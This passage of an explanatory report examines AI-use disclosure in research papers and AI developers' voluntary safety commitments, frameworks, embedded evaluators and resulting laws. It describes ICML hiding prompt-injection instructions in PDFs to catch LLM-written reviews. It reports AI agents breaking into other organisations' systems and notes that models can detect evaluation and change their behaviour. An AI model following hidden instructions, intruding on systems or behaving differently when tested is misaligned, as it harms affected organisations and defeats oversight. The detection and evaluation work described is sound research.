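The true rate of disclosure is probably higher than 0.1 per cent. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found one disclosure in its sample of engineering articles from 2023, but disclosures in 1.1 per cent of those from 2024 and 3.7 per cent of those from 2025. It attributes the difference from He and Bu's figure to their reliance on mostly open-access copies, which would miss many articles published by Elsevier. Most of the engineering disclosures came from Elsevier's journals, which ask authors for a separate declaration on generative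 AI. Authors seem far more likely to disclose when a publisher asks them to on a form. The form may remind them to disclose, or it may make silence feel more like lying. Either effect could occur without any change in what their colleagues think.

Even 3.7 per cent is well below most estimates of use. Liang et al. (2025) looked for shifts in word frequency across 1.1 million papers, and estimated that by September 2024 large language models (LLMs) had modified up to 22 per cent of computer science papers and up to 9 per cent of those in mathematics and the Nature journals. These estimates cover other fields and an earlier period, so they aren't directly comparable with the engineering figure, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Gray's *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) also points to evidence that authors conceal or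 play down their use of LLMs.

Disclosure is much more common in some other settings. *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami's study for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that 17 per cent of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge LLM use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that 64 per cent of submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, contained a disclosure. The share was 40 per cent at EMNLP, a language-technology conference where authors fill in a checklist.

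The high disclosure rates at these conferences may have causes other than a norm, even though the conferences did not strictly enforce their rules. ICLR had warned that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use without review, and authors could not know how often it would do so. Machine-learning researchers also have less reason to be embarrassed about using the technology they study.

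Some AI disclosure statements are of doubtful value. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. These are under 1 per cent of the 12,577 disclosures collected, but they are a clear case of compliance for show, since 95 unrelated teams are unlikely to have used AI in exactly the same way.

### A conference that enforced its rule on reviewers

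In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) caught hundreds of reviewers breaking a rule they had explicitly accepted. Reviewers worked under either a complete ban on LLMs or a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ban applied only to reviewers who had asked for it or had accepted either policy.

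The organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF to include two phrases in the review. A person would not see the instruction, but an LLM would usually follow it. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by chance, and a person checked every case. They estimated the risk of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

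ICML caught 506 reviewers who had used LLMs to help write 795 reviews despite a ban on doing so. Many of them were authors who had to review for the conference to have their own submissions considered. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these authors, about 2 per cent of all submissions.

The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of the total, but this understates how often reviewers broke the ban. The total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs. If the ban covered half of all reviews, for example, the rate among those would be about 2 per cent. The trap also caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to an LLM and pasted its answer. The method was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, and anyone who knew about it could get around it.

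These reviewers knew the rule and had reason to believe that others accepted it, because authors and reviewers had asked for it. ICML's *LLM Policy* also warned that offenders might lose their own submissions. Most of those who cheated presumably thought that nobody would notice. Some may also have agreed to the ban reluctantly, because a co-author wanted it. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* required anyone whose paper required the ban to be willing to review under it too.

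These figures do not show how much LLM use the ban prevented, because Agarwal and colleagues report no comparable rate for reviewers under the permissive policy. ICML assigned some policies at random as part of an experiment. If it published the detection rates under each policy for reviewers who were happy with either, the difference would show how much the ban reduced the pasting of LLM output.

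The mass rejection will make next year's figures harder to interpret. If fewer reviewers are caught pasting in LLM output, fear of losing a paper will be an obvious explanation, but some reviewers will have learned to strip out hidden instructions. Co-authors could lose their paper too, so they now have a reason to ask whether a colleague wrote the reviews unaided. That would be bystander enforcement, though it would depend on the penalty.

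### Why honest users pay more

An unusual weakness of disclosure rules is that complying can damage a person's reputation. In the esteem model, people gain esteem by following a rule. An author who discloses AI use shows honesty, but readers may care more about the AI use itself.

In 13 experiments reported in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who said nothing. Being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more than disclosing did, so hiding AI use is risky, though someone who uses it only to polish a few paragraphs will probably not be caught. In other experiments that year, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people expected colleagues to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and that they were largely right.

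Mathematicians have described the same worry. *The Disclosure Tax*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it to others still hesitate to mention it in a paper because "it might get us judged". *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) adds that writing a disclosure takes real effort and that authors worry about how it frames their use of AI.

The size of this disadvantage depends on what readers assume about authors who stay silent. Suppose there are 100 papers, and readers mark down a paper by 10 points if they know AI helped write it. They mark down papers with no disclosure in proportion to the share they think involved AI, and they guess this share correctly.

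| Papers that used AI | Papers that disclose it | Mark-down for disclosing | Mark-down for silence | Cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 10 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 95 | 50 | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

In the first row, 54 of the 94 silent papers used AI, so readers are suspicious of all of them. When 50 authors disclose, only 10 of the 50 silent papers used AI. Readers then have less reason to suspect a silent paper, so the remaining users gain more by hiding their use. A disclosure norm can therefore make hiding more tempting as it spreads, as long as many people still don't use AI. Once 95 of the 100 papers use it, staying silent gives authors almost no protection from suspicion, and disclosing does them little harm.

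Disclosing AI use would also harm authors less if readers stopped looking down on AI-assisted work. A compulsory declaration doesn't change how readers judge that work, but an author who wants to hide AI use must now write something false, which is harder on the conscience than staying silent and riskier if it comes out. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed statements, and that researchers should treat them as part of the research instead of a chore.

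### Did a declaration make mathematicians disclose?

Large numbers of mathematicians began to disclose AI use during 2026, around the time many of them publicly endorsed doing so. A working group that grew out of a conference in Leiden published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. Its first recommendation to individual mathematicians is to disclose the use of automated tools in a separate section of each paper. Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the group, told Gizmodo that this might be the easiest recommendation to adopt.

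The *Leiden Declaration* carries no penalty, but it should be better evidence of what mathematicians approve of than a technology company's terms of use. Mathematicians helped to write it, thousands have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The number of signatures may understate support for disclosure. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* mentions several mathematicians who declined to sign because they would sometimes credit an AI system as an author, which the declaration rejects.

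For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), Jin, Ke and Sui used an LLM to search all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August for statements about AI. The table is calculated from their monthly counts. A substantive contribution means help with the mathematics itself, such as constructing or checking a proof. Lesser help includes editing, coding and literature searches.

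| 2026 | Disclosed any AI use | Disclosed a substantive contribution | Disclosed only lesser help |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.7% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| April | 5.5% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| May | 7.8% | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| June | 9.3% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| July | 14.9% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| 1–20 August | 24.1% | 14.1% | 10.1% |

Other counts show the same overall trend. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August. Only 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution, so the two studies evidently defined a substantial contribution differently. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read 152 new papers in two fields in mid-September and found that 61 (40 per cent) disclosed AI use.

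Disclosure was already rising before the declaration appeared, by about two-fifths between April and May. It grew by only a fifth between May and June, then by about three-fifths in July and again in August. The faster growth could be a delayed response to the declaration, as signatures accumulated and authors finished new papers. But AI systems were also solving famous problems that summer, including the Jacobian conjecture, with a counterexample in July, so mathematicians had much more AI help to disclose.

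The June declaration notes that many journals and professional organisations already had guidelines on disclosure. A week earlier, Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) observed that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics in refusing to list AI tools as authors. The declaration therefore followed a norm that was already forming, though it may have strengthened that norm.

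There is some evidence that authors became more willing to disclose AI use, in addition to having more of it to report. Mathematicians had been polishing their English with chatbots for years, and Liang and colleagues' estimate for the field was already as high as 9 per cent in 2024. Yet in March 2026 only 3 per cent of preprints disclosed help with language or formatting. That share rose from 4 per cent in May to 14 per cent in August, and the practice itself is unlikely to have more than tripled in three months. Some authors may have mentioned editing only because they were already disclosing help with a proof. But the share in the last column of the table, which excludes those papers, also more than doubled over the same period.

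New users and better models could account for part of that increase, especially for coding and literature searches. Punishment is a less likely cause, because more than half of the papers De Bie read in September had no AI statement and appeared on the server anyway. Admitting AI use may have come to carry less stigma as readers began to assume that everyone used AI, as in the last row of the stigma example. That would be a norm effect working through a descriptive norm, but nobody seems to have asked mathematicians during these months what they believed about their colleagues.

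De Bie also tried some bystander enforcement, writing politely and individually to the 152 papers' authors to ask that they disclose any AI use or state that they had used none. De Bie had received 33 replies at the time of writing. Some authors refused to name the model they had used, but several promised to add a statement in their next revision. Without a comparison group that got no email, we can't tell how many would have added one anyway. Still, an author who has heard from a colleague in the same small field knows that someone is reading, which a publisher's guidelines can't convey.

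Researchers could test the declaration's effect more directly by tracking its signatories' papers. These are easy to find because signatories confirm their identity with ORCID, a system that gives each researcher a unique number. If signatories' rate of disclosure rose more after they signed than the rate among similar mathematicians who never signed, that would be some evidence that the declaration had an effect, though people may also sign when they decide to be more open.

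Voluntary disclosure will soon be harder to study, at least in journals. Springer, one of the largest publishers of mathematics, told the editorial board on which De Bie serves that it would make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. After that, a further rise in disclosure at its journals will be poor evidence of a norm, because authors will have to include a statement.

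## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers

AI developers make safety promises about models and computer systems that very few outsiders can inspect, whereas mathematicians who sign the Leiden Declaration make a promise about papers that their colleagues can read. Developers usually face no penalty for breaking their promises, but a promise can still affect a company if rivals, employees, journalists or lawmakers act on it. Some of these effects work through norms, and others depend on a penalty that comes later or from a different law.

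### How a promise without a penalty can bind a company

One company's promise can become a standard for its rivals. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that named dangerous abilities its models might develop, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards each ability would require. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This may have been a norm effect, in which both companies came to feel that a serious developer ought to have such a document. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and that request is another possible explanation.

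Employees and journalists can use a promise to show that a company has fallen short. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the research, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. Because OpenAI had named a figure, a complaint about priorities became evidence of a broken promise. The report didn't get the researchers more computing power, because OpenAI had already disbanded the team.

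Lawmakers can turn voluntary commitments into legal requirements. California did this in 2025 by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those the leading companies already had.

Consumer-protection agencies can treat a false promise as deception, even if no law required the company to make it. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled in 2011 by accepting an order not to mislead users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay 5 billion dollars for violating that order. A first broken promise, with no order yet in place, may cost a company much less. A safety pledge is also harder to prove false than a claim about privacy settings, particularly if the company stated only an intention.

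A developer that keeps a voluntary commitment because it fears a regulator or wants to prevent a new law is responding to an expected sanction, even though the commitment itself carries none. Pressure from rivals, staff and the public is closer to a norm effect, but researchers can seldom tell from records of what companies did which pressure influenced them.

### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

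Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest. Some of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

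OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). The other nine companies that signed in 2023 scored between about 37 and 53 per cent, and Apple scored 13. The average score was 53 per cent, but averages varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% | Many signatories make neither and got the points anyway |
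| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported its model's capabilities |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Attacking their own models to find flaws | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
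| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper also gives the average score for protecting them as 23 per cent. The two averages differ only because Palantir gets no points in the text and full marks in one of the tables.

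These scores probably understate what companies did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to reveal how they protect their model weights, since that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that for each weight-security indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, so others could presumably disclose more without much danger.

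Some companies also claimed credit that the researchers refused, a mild form of compliance for show. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information, although the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but didn't say whether they covered its AI systems.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

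Even perfect scores would show only that companies acted as they had promised, and some were already doing so before they made the promises. In March 2023, OpenAI described outside experts' attempts to misuse GPT-4, four months before it promised the White House to use such experts. The main industry group for labelling the origin of images was founded in 2021, and six of the eight signatories that make images or audio sit on its steering committee. This may explain much of the highest score in the table.

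The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight about 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers scored them, so extra time is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better to begin with. If so, signing reflected companies' existing good behaviour more than it caused them to behave well.

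To estimate the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and from similar companies that never signed. Suppose that signatories' scores rose from 40 to 53 per cent while non-signatories' scores rose from 30 to 40. The commitments would account for about 3 of the 13 points if both groups would otherwise have improved by the same number of points. This comparison would miss part of the effect if non-signatories copied the signatories.

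### Seoul and the rush to publish safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This deadline makes the effect of their commitments easier to see. Each framework was to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level.

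METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared such frameworks in 2025 and found twelve companies that had published one. Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories missing from its list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise made there can't have caused them. Naver, a South Korean company, published its framework in June 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs around the February 2025 deadline, and it is hard to explain that timing unless the deadline mattered. This is better evidence than the White House scores that a promise without a penalty can change what companies do, or at least when they do it.

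But some companies met the deadline with little substance. xAI published a draft that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that date, and published one in August 2025.

The Seoul commitments also gave critics a standard to cite. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The commitments called for transparency but did not explicitly require a report on the day of release, so both sides could find support in the text.

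### Companies can rewrite their own promises

A company can often change an inconvenient promise without anyone else's approval. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. The standard no longer covered theft of the model's weights by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a central promise of its 2023 policy, to stop training more capable models if it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

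OpenAI wrote the same concern into its framework in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A clause like this gives the least careful rival a great deal of influence. Suppose that OpenAI has five rivals, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping comparable safeguards. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is

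0.9⁵ = 0.59

so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one rival gives OpenAI grounds to relax. In the threshold model, a company that insists on every rival's compliance is like the last of the ten friends to leave social media. If several companies adopt the clause, one defection could release them all.

Revisions can also strengthen a framework, and without them it would soon be out of date, since developers keep discovering new risks. The same OpenAI update removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities the company tracks under its framework, but five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. These two changes suggest that developers did not yet share a norm about which dangers a framework must cover.

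### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic's evaluators?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic pledged to do so whether or not others followed (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Within a day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

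Both companies then announced programmes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Apollo Research's public statements and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

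| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, records and staff |
| Company's control over reports | Can remove non-public information | Can request removal of confidential information |
| What evaluators may say about removals | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | How removals limit the conclusions |

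OpenAI's programme was narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

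Altman's reply is good evidence of imitation, because he named a rival's promise and offered to match it. But he also said that slowing down had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, so the company may already have been considering something similar. Publicly matching a promise is also much easier than carrying it out.

The two companies may also have been reacting to the same events. Both had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had caused particular alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A company could draw that lesson from the attack regardless of what its rivals did.

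Political pressure was growing too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 29 September, both companies signed the White House accord. It calls for internal controls, a separate internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord also mentions the possibility of later laws, so a company might comply to avoid stricter rules.

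In its own explanation, Anthropic cited both its September pledge and the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that OpenAI presented its programme as meeting the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI plausibly met the accord but not the pledge. Imitation therefore explains Altman's statement better than it explains what OpenAI built two months later.

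Evaluators had already been gaining access to developers' models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. Evaluators may themselves have spread some of the terms of access. Both METR and Apollo Research secured the right to explain how a company's restrictions affected their findings, and Apollo Research calls this an essential part of its agreement. Evaluators who insist on the same terms with every developer can create a common standard even if the developers ignore each other's agreements.

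The accord's other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, could help test these explanations. The accord calls on all of them to use an outside auditor or evaluator, and Stan reported that the companies later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. By the time Meta signed, it had disclosed an incident similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic, so if the incidents were the main cause, Meta should go further than the other three. If any of the four uses Anthropic's terms to give evaluators much broader access than the accord requires, that would be stronger evidence of imitation than OpenAI's short pilots.

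### What evaluators can see and do

Embedded evaluators partly answer the objection that outsiders can't observe most of what a developer does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under Anthropic's new arrangement, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and NPR reports that the findings prompted concern and calls for regulation. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

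Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero (2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). This is an important protection, but readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to deserve that trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Such ties could make evaluators reluctant to embarrass Anthropic, though they don't prove that any finding was wrong.

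Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a standard definition of accountability, which requires that someone be able to observe the conduct, demand an explanation and impose consequences. Evaluators inside a company can observe the conduct and perhaps demand an explanation, but they depend on readers of their reports, such as customers, investors, employees and lawmakers, to impose consequences.

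Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Even with complete access, an evaluator could therefore confirm that a company had run every test it promised and still be wrong about how the model would behave in ordinary use.

### Where to draw a shared line

In late November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that the limits would rise over time, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such an agreement could ease the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its own policy, since no company would have to stop alone. A clear shared limit could also act as a focal point.

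The proposal needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next two words of a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is

1 / √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

which means that it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A lower number means better prediction. Every developer can calculate it, and evaluators inside the companies could check the result on text that the models have never seen.

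Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to work together, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. A model can also improve through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and developers reward success. This training could make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and a model could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

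The dispute is partly about the purpose of a shared line. A single number makes it easy to see whether a rival has crossed the line, which matters if each company will hold back only while the others do. But it does little for safety if it is only loosely related to danger. Tests of specific abilities, such as hacking or designing a virus, would track the danger more closely, though companies would have to agree on the tests and keep replacing them as models improved. As a compromise, companies could use perplexity to trigger a closer inspection and base the decision on the more specific tests. Kaplan's objection would still apply to a model that became dangerous without triggering the inspection.

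Companies also need to know that they can legally agree on a limit. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals because such agreements can keep products worse or prices higher. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would permit conversations about safety. Constantin reports that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. Its guidance offers some protection to rivals that set standards together, but only for sustainability standards.

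Both companies have at least begun to publish the figures an agreement would need. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's release of its perplexity data an "excellent sign". Such disclosure could spread more easily than a limit, because it burdens a company less and others can see immediately who has done it.

### Which promises became law

Several of the 2023 commitments now have counterparts in law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers the largest developers of advanced models. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for those that pose the greatest risks. The table leaves out details and exceptions.

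| Promise to the White House | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Report publicly on capabilities and risks | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Keep technical documents for regulators |
| Attack models to find flaws | Publish a summary of risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part | Test the riskiest models, including by attacking them |
| Protect model weights | Describe in the framework how the company secures unreleased weights | Protect the riskiest models against cyberattack |
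| Share information about dangers | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Report serious incidents to regulators |
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | Include hidden marks, under a separate law | Make AI output detectable |

Neither place made the promise to work on society's greatest challenges a legal duty, and it is hard to see how a court would decide whether a company had done enough about climate change.

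California's law clearly draws on the voluntary frameworks. In its opening section, the legislature found that major developers had already adopted them, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The companies could hardly argue that a duty they already claimed to meet was impossible, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The voluntary commitments may also have limited how far the law went. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The law that passed a year later was much closer to what companies had volunteered to do.

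The case for such influence is weaker in Europe. The European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the first companies made their promises to the White House. The voluntary frameworks more plausibly influenced the code of practice that explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, since the code also asks developers to define unacceptable levels of risk. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but both must still obey the Act.

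The two laws' penalties differ greatly. California can seek up to 1 million dollars for each violation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion dollars, more than a million times that maximum. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

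SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published and, if it makes an important change, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can still lower its standards, because the law mostly leaves their content to the company. But until it publishes the change, the state can punish it for breaking the old standards.
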